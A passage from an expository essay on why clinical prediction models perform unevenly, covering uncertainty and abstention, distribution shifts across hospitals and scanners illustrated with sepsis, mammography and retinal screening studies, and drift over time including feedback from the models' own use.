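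It also doesn't tell the woman how much weight to give her own result. That depends on what a wrong decision would cost her. The 10% threshold sets one cancer found against nine needless operations, so for a woman whose true risk is *r*, the expected gain from the extensive operation, counted in cancers found, is

gain = *r* − (1 − *r*)/9

At a risk of 10%, the gain from operating is zero, so both decisions are equally good. The gain is 0.02 at 12% and 0.56 at 60%, so wrongly withholding the operation loses 25 times as much at 60% as at 12% (calculated before rounding). If two models estimate her risk at 9% and 12%, their disagreement hardly matters, even though it reverses the decision. But if they estimate it at 5% and 60%, relying on the wrong one could seriously harm her, and the hospital's good average results don't justify ignoring that disagreement.

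### Showing the uncertainty, or declining to answer

Anyone who thinks an arbitrary decision wrongs the patient will want her to know when her result is unstable. Barreñada and colleagues start from the opposing view but reach much the same practical conclusion. They say that doctors should acknowledge the uncertainty when they discuss treatment, and that a model should inform care without dictating it.

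In *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* (2025), Riley, Collins and colleagues recommend that every model come with a measure of its uncertainty. They built one model of death after a heart attack from 40,830 patients and another from 500. The model built from 500 patients estimated one patient's risk at 24%, with an interval from about 8% to 58%. A doctor who saw only the 24% could easily mistake it for a reliable estimate. Patient groups told the researchers that they would generally want to know about the uncertainty, and one member, whose family had been given a 70% chance of survival, called it "ethically mandatory" to tell patients.

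Riley and colleagues don't want doctors to show uncertainty intervals to every patient. A risk of 30% is already hard to explain, and adding a range may cause anxiety without changing the patient's decision. The case is stronger for showing the range to clinicians, regulators and guideline writers, because they decide whether to use the model.

The intervals Riley and colleagues describe mainly capture estimation uncertainty. A doctor told that a patient's risk is "9.1% to 9.9%" may trust that range more than 9.5% alone, although a few reasonable changes to the model could move the estimate to 5% or 16%. An interval should therefore come with a statement of what it leaves out, and preferably with the results of some alternative models.

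A model can also abstain and leave the case to a clinician. Li and Engelhard propose that a model give a recommendation only if the whole interval lies on one side of the treatment threshold. With a 10% threshold, the model would give a confident "no" for an interval of 9.1% to 9.9% and no answer for one of 5% to 16%. The rule is only as good as the interval, and if developers included every source of uncertainty, a model might abstain for a large share of the patients near the threshold.

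Lockfisch and colleagues had up to ten networks read each image and abstain unless all agreed. The answers that remained were generally more accurate and more consistent. But on chest X-rays the networks sometimes all made the same mistake, so they gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining.

On the individual view, abstaining is right whenever equally good models disagree, since no single answer is justified. On the population view, it is right only if the patients referred to a clinician when the model abstains do better than they would have with the model's answer. A hospital can test whether they do but can't assume it, because doctors may also disagree about the cases on which the models disagree.

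There is also no safe default when models disagree about a patient's risk. The prison study found that assigning each inmate the lowest risk estimated by any of the models dealt effectively with the disagreement. But in ovarian surgery, always using the lowest estimate would miss cancers, and using the highest would lead to needless operations.

It is also unclear how much disagreement between models affects patients when a doctor makes the final decision. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a study of college admissions, points out that researchers have generally not tested whether such disagreement changes people's decisions. A doctor who examines the patient may overrule an odd result or follow whichever model the hospital bought.

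## How differences between hospitals, equipment and patients change performance

The fourth premise of the argument from good data is that the patients, equipment and clinical practice where a model is used resemble those in its data. This is often false, because hospitals treat different people, buy different scanners and disagree about what counts as a disease. Some of these differences don't harm a model's performance, and a hospital can calculate the effect of some others in advance, depending on which part of the data has changed.

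### Four kinds of shift

Let *X* be everything a model receives about a patient, and let *Y* be 1 if the patient has the condition and 0 if not. The distribution *P*(*X*, *Y*) gives the frequency of every combination of the two. It splits into factors in two ways:

*P*(*X*, *Y*) = *P*(*X*) × *P*(*Y* | *X*) = *P*(*Y*) × *P*(*X* | *Y*)

*P*(*X*) is the mix of inputs, and *P*(*Y* | *X*) is the true risk of the condition for patients with given inputs. *P*(*Y*) is how common the condition is, and *P*(*X* | *Y*) is the mix of inputs among patients who have the condition and among those who don't. A distribution shift is any change in *P*(*X*, *Y*), and its effect depends on which of these factors changes.

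| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | *P*(*X*) | *P*(*Y* \| *X*) | A hospital with older patients |
| Label shift | *P*(*Y*) | *P*(*X* \| *Y*) | A clinic where the disease is rarer |
| Concept shift | *P*(*Y* \| *X*) | Sometimes *P*(*X*) | A hospital that defines sepsis differently |
| Acquisition shift | How equipment turns a patient into *X* | The patients and their diseases | New software on a scanner |

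To describe acquisition shift, let *Z* be the actual state of the patient's body, and suppose the image *X* depends on the disease *Y* only through *Z*. Then *P*(*X*, *Y*) is the sum of *P*(*X* | *Z*) × *P*(*Z*, *Y*) over all states *Z*, and a new scanner changes only *P*(*X* | *Z*). Someone who saw only the images and diagnoses might mistake this change for a covariate shift, a concept shift or both.

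### A different mix of patients

Suppose a model is wrong for 5% of younger patients and 20% of older ones. At a hospital where 90% of patients are younger, its overall error rate is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 20% = 6.5%. At a hospital with equal numbers of each, it is 12.5%. The overall error rate almost doubles even though the model's accuracy within each age group is the same at both hospitals.

The second hospital could have worked this out before buying the model. It needs only the error rate for each age group and the ages of its own patients. In general, one can reweight each test patient by how much more common such patients are at the new hospital:

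error at new hospital = average over old patients of [*P*new(*X*) / *P*old(*X*)] × error

In the example, the weights are 0.5/0.9 for younger patients and 0.5/0.1 for older ones. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, 2026) builds on this formula and sets out what it requires. The original data must include every kind of patient the new hospital treats, because weighting can't compensate for a group with no test patients. The relationship between inputs and outcome must also be the same in both places, which the new hospital can't check without outcomes for its own patients.

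A different mix of patients can also change the AUC, because some pairs of patients are easier to rank than others. Many pairs in an emergency department are easy, such as a patient with a sprained ankle and one with a fever and low blood pressure. If the patients with sprained ankles go elsewhere, only the harder pairs are left.

This effect is large for the second version of the Epic Sepsis Model. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran it silently on 198,494 encounters at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts health system that had trained the model on its own past patients (*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*). The overall AUC was 0.89. It was 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department, because this group excludes the many people who were well enough to go home. It was 0.95 for patients triage nurses rated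 "less urgent" and 0.74 for those who needed immediate attention.

Two hospitals could report AUCs of 0.89 and 0.75 for the same model, even if it worked equally well for similar patients at both. A lower AUC at a new hospital may therefore not mean that the model has "failed to generalize".

### A rarer disease

Suppose a model has a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, and a hospital where 20% of patients have the disease shares it with a clinic where only 2% do. If sick and healthy patients look the same in both places, sensitivity and specificity stay at 90%. For every 1,000 patients, the alarms divide like this:

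| | Hospital, 20% sick | Clinic, 2% sick |
|---|---|---|
| Sick patients flagged | 180 of 200 | 18 of 20 |
| Healthy patients flagged | 80 of 800 | 98 of 980 |
| Share of alarms that are true | 69% | 16% |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |

A clinic that monitored only accuracy would not notice that more than five out of six alarms were now false. The AUC would not change either.

Predicted risks do go wrong, but there is a simple correction. Expressed as odds, the risk for a patient with given inputs changes in proportion to the odds of the disease:

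new odds = old odds × (odds of disease at the clinic / odds of disease at the hospital)

The odds of disease are 2/98 at the clinic and 20/80 at the hospital, so the multiplier is about 0.08. A patient whose predicted risk is 50%, which is odds of 1, has a risk of about 7.5% at the clinic. A developer can make this correction without retraining the model, provided the clinic knows how common the disease is among its patients.

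The difference between the Massachusetts hospitals is close to a pure label shift. Sepsis occurred in 3.9% of encounters at the academic hospitals and 0.9% at two small "critical access" hospitals. The AUC was almost the same, at 0.88 and 0.89. But the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarizes the share of alarms that are correct on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.25 at the academic hospitals and 0.12 at the small ones. The small hospitals had only 102 cases, so the 0.12 is imprecise, but its 95% confidence interval of 0.09 to 0.18 is well below 0.25.

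### A different definition or treatment

In a concept shift, patients who look identical in the data have different outcomes in different places. Suppose two hospitals each have 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have a blood value above 10, including 50 with a value above 12. The first hospital diagnoses a disease when the value is above 10, and the second when it is above 12. A model that reproduces the first hospital's diagnoses perfectly will flag 100 patients at the second, and 50 of them will be false positives by the second hospital's threshold.

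Differences in treatment can also change a model's performance. If 20% of patients with certain test results die at one hospital and 10% die at another that treats them sooner, a model calibrated at the first will predict twice the true risk at the second. This can happen even when both hospitals' records are accurate, and no amount of data from the first hospital would show how patients fare at the second.

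Dutta and colleagues isolated the effect of how sepsis is defined by scoring one model on the same encounters against three definitions. All three include signs of organ damage, but they use different evidence of infection and date the start of sepsis differently.

| Definition | Main use | Encounters with sepsis | AUC | Area under precision-recall curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Clinical research | 2.9% | 0.89 | 0.24 |
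| SEP-1 | Rating US hospitals | 1.2% | 0.94 | 0.16 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 2.0% | 0.85 | 0.11 |

The health system had trained the model on Sepsis-3, but its AUC was highest for SEP-1. The model's alarms were most often right under Sepsis-3, partly because that definition counts the most cases. The model's measured performance therefore depends on which definition of sepsis is used, and doctors, regulators and public health officials have reasons to choose different ones.

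The first version of Epic's sepsis model is the best-known example of a model performing worse in outside testing than its developer reported. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, and hundreds of hospitals adopted the model. Researchers at the University of Michigan then tested it on 38,455 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019 and found an AUC of 0.63. At the alert threshold they examined, the model flagged 18% of all hospitalized patients but missed 67% of those with sepsis.

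*Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, from the University of Michigan's health policy institute (IHPI), attributes the gap between the claimed and measured accuracy to different definitions of sepsis. Epic, the tool's developer, had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use differently, and counted it as starting when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The researchers used criteria closer to those of federal agencies and excluded scores produced after a clinician had intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said the model therefore predicted the cases clinicians noticed, at the moment they noticed them, even though clinicians miss some cases. He also said Epic's analysis was not wrong, since the two sides disagreed about what to predict.

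Later tests of this version produced an even wider range. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. The studies behind these two extremes measured performance differently, so the range doesn't show how much hospitals differ. According to Dutta and colleagues, the 0.83 came from a study that identified sepsis by diagnostic codes. The 0.47 came from one that counted only predictions made before treatment began, and the same study found 0.62 without that restriction.

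Some apparent concept shifts only reflect differences in who gets tested. Many diseases enter the record only if a doctor orders a test. Suppose that at each of two hospitals, 10% of patients with certain symptoms have a blood clot. One hospital scans all of these patients. The other scans only those who look especially ill, and finds clots in 30% of them. Anyone who compared only the scanned patients would conclude that patients with the same symptoms were three times as likely to have a clot at the second hospital.

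Ulichney and Coston give a way to correct for this by giving more weight to tested patients of a kind that doctors rarely test. It works only if the data include the factors that determined who was tested. It would fail, for example, if doctors decided by how ill a patient looked and didn't record that.

The links between a model's inputs and the outcome it predicts can also vary within one hospital. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* compared nine services at a single hospital. In the emergency department, 95.1% of the clinical variables were statistically significantly associated with sepsis, compared with 37.7% in intensive care. Lactate, a blood marker, was the only variable linked to sepsis in all nine services. Significance depends on the number of patients as well as the strength of the link, so these percentages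 may exaggerate the difference between departments. Scores based on fixed rules became less accurate where their variables were less informative, while machine learning models were more stable, perhaps because they could use other variables.

### One sepsis model at four health systems

Different definitions of sepsis can't explain all of the variation between hospitals. Wong and colleagues tested both versions of the Epic model at four health systems from 2023 to 2025, using the Sepsis-3 definition at every site. The first version's AUC still ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. The second version did better at every site, and its AUCs were closer together.

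| Second version | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that catches 60% of sepsis cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged encounters with sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |
| Sepsis cases left out for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

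The scores in the second row matter most to a hospital about to start using the model. A threshold of 14 in Michigan caught the same share of sepsis cases as a threshold of 37 at Emory, in Georgia. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have missed far more than 40% of its cases.

Wong and colleagues suggest several reasons for the differences. Sepsis that begins before patients reach the hospital seems easier to predict than sepsis that develops there, often in people who are already very ill. The model did better at Emory and MetroHealth, where more cases began in the emergency department. Michigan and Oregon supplied data only from large referral centers, which see more complicated patients. University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes an earlier comparison that found the same pattern for the model's first version,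 which did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer and more patients with several conditions.

The last row of the table concerns how quickly a hospital completes blood tests. Epic advises customers to ignore scores from the first hour unless a blood count is available. In Michigan, 30% of sepsis patients met the criteria within that hour and without a blood count, so the model had no usable score for them in time. Wong and colleagues left these patients out of the AUC, so the 0.82 describes only the other 70%.

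All four sites had fine-tuned the second version on data from their own past patients. That may be why its AUCs varied less than those of the first version, although the study can't separate the effect of fine-tuning from that of the other improvements. Even with local training, the model performed better at some sites than at others. The highest achievable accuracy may be lower at hospitals whose patients are harder to predict.

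### A different machine

Suppose a model's scores for healthy patients follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, while those for sick patients follow the same curve centered on 2.56. A threshold of 1.28 then gives a sensitivity and specificity of 90%. If a software update makes every image slightly brighter and this raises every score by 1, the model will flag 99% of sick patients instead of 90%, but also 39% of healthy ones instead of 10%. The AUC stays at 0.96 because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change their order. Raising the threshold by 1 would return both sensitivity and specificity to 90%.

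Researchers in northeast Scotland tested Mia, a commercial system from the London company Kheiron Medical Technologies, on 55,916 past screenings from the region's breast screening service, carried out from 2016 to 2019. Mia gives each set of mammograms a score from 0 to 1 and recommends recalling the woman for more tests if the score reaches a threshold. Kheiron had trained and tested Mia on images from four manufacturers, including the one that made the Scottish machines, but had not evaluated it on the model of machine used there.

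The AUC was high, at 0.95, but with the preset threshold Mia would have recalled 47.7% of the women, compared with the 5.0% the service actually recalled. Kheiron then used some of the Scottish data to calculate a higher threshold. When the researchers plotted the results by month, they saw that the recall rate had jumped suddenly on each of four machines, but on different dates.

The dates matched an update to the machines' software, from version 1.7 to 1.8. Mia had not changed, but its monthly recall rate at the new threshold ranged from 8.3% to 13.2% with the old software and from 23.8% to 38.6% with the new. Because the machines received the update at different times, a change in the women or the season is unlikely to explain the difference. The update did not affect the human readers. The first reader's sensitivity was 85.4% before the update and 87.9% after, and specificity hardly changed.

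Kheiron finally set one threshold for each software version, 0.2712 and 0.4319. With these, Mia would have recalled 13.0% of the women in the remaining data and caught 277 of the 303 cancers that screening had found. The first human reader recalled 5.4% and caught 261. Mia would also have recalled 47 of the 138 women whose cancers were found only between screenings. Mia could rank mammograms well all along, but nobody could have used that ability without local data. The service would also have needed to know about the software update, and few hospitals would think to tell their AI supplier about one.

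Sharma and Ng (2023), in a study with a Kheiron co-author, concluded that the company's AI has potential across different screening programs, equipment and countries. This is compatible with the Scottish results if "potential" means that the software can rank images well in many places, but it would be wrong if it meant that a clinic could install it with its standard settings.

Newer software has had the same problem. Google's mammography system did well on past cases from UK screening services. Kelly and colleagues then ran it on 9,266 new cases at 12 sites, without letting it affect care. They found a distribution shift large enough to require recalibrating the threshold. There were many past cases, with more than three years of follow-up, so a shortage of good data is not a plausible explanation.

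### Photographs that the software would not read

A clinic's images depend on more than its equipment, as Google found with a different system in Thailand. The country had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and only around 200 retinal specialists to check them for diabetic eye disease. Under the plan, nurses would photograph patients' eyes and software would read the pictures on the spot.

The software had already done well on Thai patients. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) tested an algorithm on 25,326 photographs from the national screening program. All of them were gradable, meaning clear enough to assess, so the test could measure how well the software reads good photographs but not how often a clinic will take bad ones.

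Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at 11 Thai clinics that used the system. They found that working conditions affected its performance and that the software rejected many photographs as ungradable. Retinal photographs need a wide pupil, and pupils narrow in bright light, so a nurse who can't darken the room will get worse pictures even with a good camera.

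The usual accuracy figures don't count rejected photographs as errors. If software is right about 95% of the photographs it accepts but rejects one in five, it gives a correct answer for only 76% of all photographs. Patients whose photographs are rejected may have to travel to a specialist, which the software was supposed to prevent.

A larger study of the same kind of screening found better results. Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, followed 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites from December 2018 to March 2020. For sight-threatening disease, the software had a sensitivity of 91.4%, compared with 84.8% for the retina specialists who checked the images. Specificity was about 95% for both.

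These findings are compatible with the earlier ones, because the software could be as good as a specialist at reading usable photographs even if the clinics struggled to supply them. In the larger study, 31.5% of patients got a referral, for reasons including ungradable images and poor eyesight as well as eye disease. The researchers also left out anyone whose eyes the staff could not photograph.

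When the software rejects a photograph, the nurse knows at once that it has no answer, whereas a recall that Mia made because of a software update would have looked like any other. For predictability, a model that rejects unfamiliar images is better than one that reads them all with the same apparent confidence, but only if the clinic has planned for the rejections.

### Where performance held up

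Several recent studies found little or no loss across sites. *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) tested another sepsis model, Duke University's Sepsis Watch, on 205,005 encounters from 2020 and 2021 at four emergency departments of Summa Health, a community health system. The AUC was 0.906 to 0.960, a good result for a model that came from a university hospital. But all four sites belonged to one organization, and all were emergency departments, where Epic's model also did best in Massachusetts. Its AUC for sepsis within eight hours was 0.90 in emergency departments and 0.76 in intensive care.

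The largest study with encouraging results is *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, which covers 463,094 women screened at 12 sites in Germany between 2021 and 2023. Radiologists who used AI found 6.7 breast cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 for those who didn't use it. They also recalled slightly fewer women, 37.4 per 1,000 compared with 38.3.

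Radiologists chose when to use the software, so the two groups of women may have differed in ways the researchers could not fully correct for. The figures are also averages over 12 sites, which can hide a site where the software did badly. Still, the combined results would probably not be this good if the software had failed at most sites. The radiologists probably helped, because they could overrule the software if it flagged many women for unnecessary recalls, as happened in Scotland.

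It is difficult to say how typical these results are, because few studies report external validation, a test on patients from a source not used to build the model. Marconi and Cabitza (2025), in *Show and tell*, searched nine leading medical informatics journals for machine learning articles from 2010 to 2023 and found that only 3.7% reported it. Their search covered titles, abstracts and keywords, so it probably missed some studies, but even several times that share would be small. The practice is becoming more common, since 232 of the 239 articles they found came from the last five years of the period.

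### Why a big shift can be harmless

Measuring how different a new hospital's data are generally doesn't predict how well a model will perform there. *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (Guan and Zhou, January 2026) illustrates why with an experiment on PathGen-CLIP, a model trained on 1.6 million pairs of pathology images and text. Guan and Zhou gave the model small images of lymph node tissue from five hospitals and asked whether each contained a tumor.

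Three of the hospitals used the same scanner, and Guan and Zhou treated their images as the reference. The other two hospitals each used a different scanner. Half of the images from every hospital contained tumors, so differences in how common tumors were can't explain the results. Guan and Zhou drew 20 batches of 5,000 images from each of the other two hospitals and measured how far each batch was from the reference images. They then divided that distance by the distance expected between the reference images and a random batch drawn from them.

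| | Hospital 4 | Hospital 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Shift by two common measures | About 25 times normal | About 25 times normal |
| Shift by Mahalanobis distance | About 130 times normal | About 270 times normal |
| Change in AUC | Fell by about 0.25 | Rose by about 0.03 to 0.05 |

The Mahalanobis distance measures how much images differ, accounting for how much each feature normally varies. By this measure, Hospital 5's images differed twice as much from the reference hospitals' images as Hospital 4's did, yet the model did slightly better at Hospital 5. At Hospital 4, the model lost much of its ability to tell tumors from healthy tissue.

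The explanation lies in how the model reaches a decision. PathGen-CLIP converts an image into a list of 512 numbers, *z*. It also converts two phrases, one describing an image of a tumor and one describing normal tissue, into lists *t*₁ and *t*₂ of the same length. It then compares the image with each phrase. Its formula for the probability of a tumor simplifies to

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α* *z*·(*t*₁ − *t*₂)))

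where *α* is a constant. The images for which *p* is exactly 0.5 form the decision boundary between "tumor" and "normal". Out of all the ways in which 512 numbers can change, only movement along the single direction *t*₁ − *t*₂ brings an image closer to the boundary or takes it farther away. A new stain could change the images enormously in the other directions without changing any prediction.

To extend the earlier bell-curve example, suppose a model uses only cell shape, and the average shape score is 2.56 higher for tumors than for healthy tissue. If a new scanner shifts the color of every image by 10 units, the AUC stays at 0.96. If another scanner blurs the cells, the images change much less, but the gap in shape scores shrinks from 2.56 to 1 and the AUC falls to 0.76.

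The model's outputs are consistent with this explanation. At the reference hospitals and Hospital 5, the predicted probabilities for tumors and healthy tissue formed two well-separated groups. At Hospital 4, both groups moved toward 0.5, and their overlap lowered the AUC.

Guan and Zhou conclude that a measure of shift can show that something has changed but not whether the change is harmful. The decision boundary argument supports this for any model that ignores some features of its input. The experiment is small, with only two outside hospitals. Each hospital's 20 batches came from a single pool of images, so their agreement shows that the measurements were precise but doesn't show that other hospitals would give similar results.

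Guan and Zhou measured shift from the three reference hospitals rather than from PathGen-CLIP's training data, which a buyer of commercial software can seldom obtain. The model had not trained on images from any of the five hospitals. Hospital 5's images may have been far from those of the reference hospitals but close to the training images, which would explain why the AUC rose. A hospital therefore needs some of its own images with confirmed diagnoses to tell whether a shift is harmful.

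## How performance changes over time and through the model's own use

Patients, equipment and clinical practice change over time after a hospital tests a model, although the fifth premise of the argument from good data assumes they stay the same. Some of these changes are unrelated to the model. Others happen because clinicians use it, which changes the care of the patients it assesses and therefore the records that later models learn from.

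### Changes from outside

A new treatment can change what happens to patients who look the same in the records. *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* gives the example of a model trained to predict COVID-19 deaths before there were vaccines, which would dangerously overestimate the risk after mass vaccination. According to *Automated Interpretation of Lung Sounds by Deep Learning in Children With Asthma*, staff also had to turn off a widely used sepsis alarm because the pandemic had changed the mix of patients.

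Other changes affect only the records. In 2015, US hospitals switched from ICD-9 diagnostic codes to ICD-10. *AI Gone Astray* (2022) estimated the effect by building sepsis models from the published input lists of two companies, Epic and Dascena. On records from a Boston hospital, the AUC of the models with Epic's inputs fell by 0.08 to 0.20 over the years. With Dascena's more stable inputs, it fell by 0.02 to 0.05. Retraining without the diagnostic codes reduced the larger drop by 0.15. These models were imitations, so the figures don't describe the commercial products.

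The same hospital had replaced the record system in its intensive care units in 2008, which changed the name and database location of every clinical measurement. *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records* (2019) trained models on data from before the switch and tested them on later data. In the worst case, the AUC of a random forest that predicted death fell by 0.29, although changing the software does not itself affect patients' health.

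### Live data and research data

A model can also lose accuracy because it moves from research data to live data. In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Ötles, Oh and colleagues (2021) separated this effect from the effect of time. Their model predicts which patients at the University of Michigan's hospital will catch *C. difficile*, a gut infection. They first tested it on a year of past records from the hospital's research database. Then they ran it live for the following year on 26,864 hospital stays, hiding the scores from clinicians so that the model couldn't influence care. Finally, they extracted the second year's records from the research database.

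| Test data | AUC | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–20, research database | 0.778 | 0.163 |
| 2020–21, research database | 0.783 | 0.186 |
| 2020–21, live data | 0.767 | 0.189 |

The first two rows differ only in time, and the last two only in how the data reached the model. The AUC rose by 0.005 with time and fell by 0.016 with the change in data infrastructure, for an overall drop of 0.011. Nearly all of the change in the Brier score came with time.

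The research database receives entries a day to a week late, after staff have had time to complete and correct them. Of the model's 8,070 inputs, 77% differed at least once between the live and research versions of a patient's day. In the first half of the live year, replacing the live medication histories with those from the research database would have raised the AUC from 0.769 to 0.787. Testing on the research database slightly overestimates the model's performance in use, because the model never has such complete data then.

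Both parts of this split are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the total drop in AUC runs from −0.033 to 0.056, so the drop could be due to chance. The Brier scores are also very poor for an infection that affects about 0.6% of patients, since giving every patient the average risk would have scored about 0.006. The model's outputs were therefore far too high to read as risks, and it is hard to say what a change in them would mean for care.

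### How common drift is, and how large

The widely quoted figure that 91% of AI models get worse with age comes from *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela, Sharp and colleagues, 2022). The researchers applied four standard methods to 32 datasets, repeatedly training a model on one year of data and comparing its error at a later date with its error just after training. Performance degraded in 91% of the 128 combinations of method and dataset, even though the researchers had chosen datasets without abrupt changes. Some models lost accuracy gradually, while others worked well for a year and then failed suddenly. On one dataset, a neural network failed suddenly while a simple linear model stayed accurate.

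The 91% figure is weak evidence about medicine. Only four of the datasets came from a hospital, and those concerned how long patients wait for an examination. The rest covered weather, flight delays and share prices. *High Time for Pathology AI* warns readers not to treat the figure as an estimate of how many pathology tools will degrade.

Studies of clinical models suggest that the ranking of patients by risk often holds up fairly well while the predicted risks become inaccurate. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four systems for 18 to 24 months while they were in use at one large healthcare organization. Nobody altered the models during that time. The table includes the calibration slope, which is 1 when predicted risks are spread out correctly and below 1 when high risks are overestimated and low risks are underestimated.

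| What the system predicts | AUC before use | AUC after six months of use | Slope before use | Slope after six months of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer to intensive care | 0.82 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| A diagnosis in outpatient clinics | 0.84 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.85 |
| Adverse outcomes after a CT or MRI scan | 0.86 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.89 |

During the first six months, the AUCs of the intensive care and sepsis systems fell by only 0.01, but their calibration slopes had already dropped to 0.88 and 0.86. The outpatient system's AUC remained nearly stable throughout. Missing and late inputs tracked the loss of calibration more closely than changes in patient demographics did, which fits the Michigan finding that how data reach a model matters. But clinicians were acting on the output of all four systems, so the systems' use may have caused some of the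 apparent drift.

Ranking can also stay fairly stable over longer periods. *Algorithmovigilance in AI-Based Oral-Health Surveillance* applied an unchanged 2016 model of severe tooth loss to US survey data from later years. By 2024, its AUC had fallen only from 0.864 to 0.850, but it predicted about 27% more cases than there were. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) describes a similar result for kidney-injury models over nine years. It also cites a study of 1.83 million hospital discharges in Maryland, in which models that predicted deaths remained effective for more than a year.

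How easily a hospital can repair drift depends on the type of drift. *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality*, a study of intensive care in the Polish region of Silesia from 2010 to 2020, distinguishes level drift from structural drift. In level drift, the predicted risks are all too high or all too low, and adjusting the model's baseline corrects them. In structural drift, the predictors' weights have become wrong, so the developer has to re-estimate the model. In Silesia, 15 of 37 adjusted links between patient characteristics and death changed significantly over the decade, but a model trained on earlier years showed only level drift because many of the changes partly canceled each other out.

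Recalibration doesn't always restore a model's accuracy. *Emerging algorithmic bias* found that three models of outcomes after surgery all got worse between 2014 and 2023. Repeated recalibration restored both calibration and accuracy for hospital readmission, but only calibration for death and pneumonia. Frequent retraining may help modestly. In a simulation with a children's emergency department, *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* found a Brier score of 0.113 with weekly retraining and 0.123 with none. It also isn't obvious which records to retrain on. *Evaluating Model Performance in Medical Datasets Over Time* (Zhou, Chen and Lipton, 2023) compared six medical data sources and found that using all past data was often best, but that recent data alone could be better for some datasets.

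### Training for plausible futures

Instead of waiting for drift and then retraining, a developer can try to prepare a model for it. Xiong, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer*, propose a method called ADAPT that does this in three steps:

1. Fit a separate model to each past year and to the current year.
2. Form weighted averages of these models and keep those that still predict reasonably well for current patients. The result is a set *C* of plausible future relationships between inputs and outcome.
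3. Choose the model whose error is smallest under the worst of these futures. If *L*(*β*, *b*) is the error of model *β* when the true relationship is *b*, the method solves min over *β* of max over *b* in *C* of *L*(*β*, *b*).

The researchers tested how well ADAPT predicted suicide attempts among mental health patients at Mass General Brigham between 2005 and 2021, a period that includes the change to ICD-10 and the start of the pandemic. When the training and test years were the same, ADAPT's average AUC was 0.815, compared with 0.800 for a model trained on all data to date and 0.763 for one trained on that year alone.

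Aging was measured as the share of a fresh model's advantage over chance that an older model had lost. After eight years, ADAPT had lost 7.7%, the model trained on all past data 12.1%, and the single-year model more than 17%. If a fresh model has an AUC of 0.85, a 7.7% loss would lower it to about 0.82. Models trained in Massachusetts with ADAPT again had the highest AUCs at Duke University's health system.

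These are good results for a method that needs no new data after deployment. But Xiong and colleagues measured only AUC, and they kept just 20 patients without a suicide attempt for every patient with one. The study therefore gives no information about calibration, which drift often damages most. The method also relies on the future resembling some mixture of the past. The researchers accept that an unprecedented event, such as a new pandemic, would need other measures.

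### When an alarm prevents the event

The drift described so far would happen even if nobody looked at the model's output. Now suppose that a sepsis alarm flags 100 patients with similar readings, of whom 60 will develop sepsis unless they receive early treatment. With early treatment, only 20 will. Let *r*₀ be the risk without early treatment (60%), *r*₁ the risk with it (20%) and *a* the share of these patients who receive it. The hospital's records will then show a risk of

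recorded risk = *a* × *r*₁ + (1 − *a*) × *r*₀

Before the hospital installs the alarm, nobody treats these patients early, so *a* is 0 and the recorded risk is 60%. If clinicians act on every alarm, *a* is 1 and the recorded risk is 20%. The alarm has prevented 40 cases, but those 40 patients appear in the records as false alarms, so the positive predictive value seems to have fallen from 60% to 20%.

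A hospital might respond by retraining the model on its latest records. The new model would correctly learn that patients with these readings develop sepsis 20% of the time. If the alarm sounds only above 30%, it will no longer sound for these patients, clinicians will stop treating them early, and 60 of the next 100 will develop sepsis. Retraining on those cases would bring the alarm back, and the cycle could start again even though every entry in the records was correct.

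*Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care Settings* (Vaid, Sawant and colleagues, 2023) simulated such effects with 130,000 intensive care admissions in New York and Boston, varying how well treatment worked and how often clinicians followed the model. When the threshold was set to catch 90% of deaths, the specificity of a model that predicted death fell by 9% to 39% after one retraining.

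Using one model can also make patient data less useful for another. A model that predicts kidney injury and helps doctors save kidneys will also prevent some deaths, which weakens the link between early signs of kidney trouble and death. When the researchers built their mortality model after such a kidney model had been in use, its specificity fell by 8% to 15%. Using the two models together reduced the effective accuracy of each by 1% to 28%. In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Vaid urges hospitals to record which patients a model's predictions have affected.

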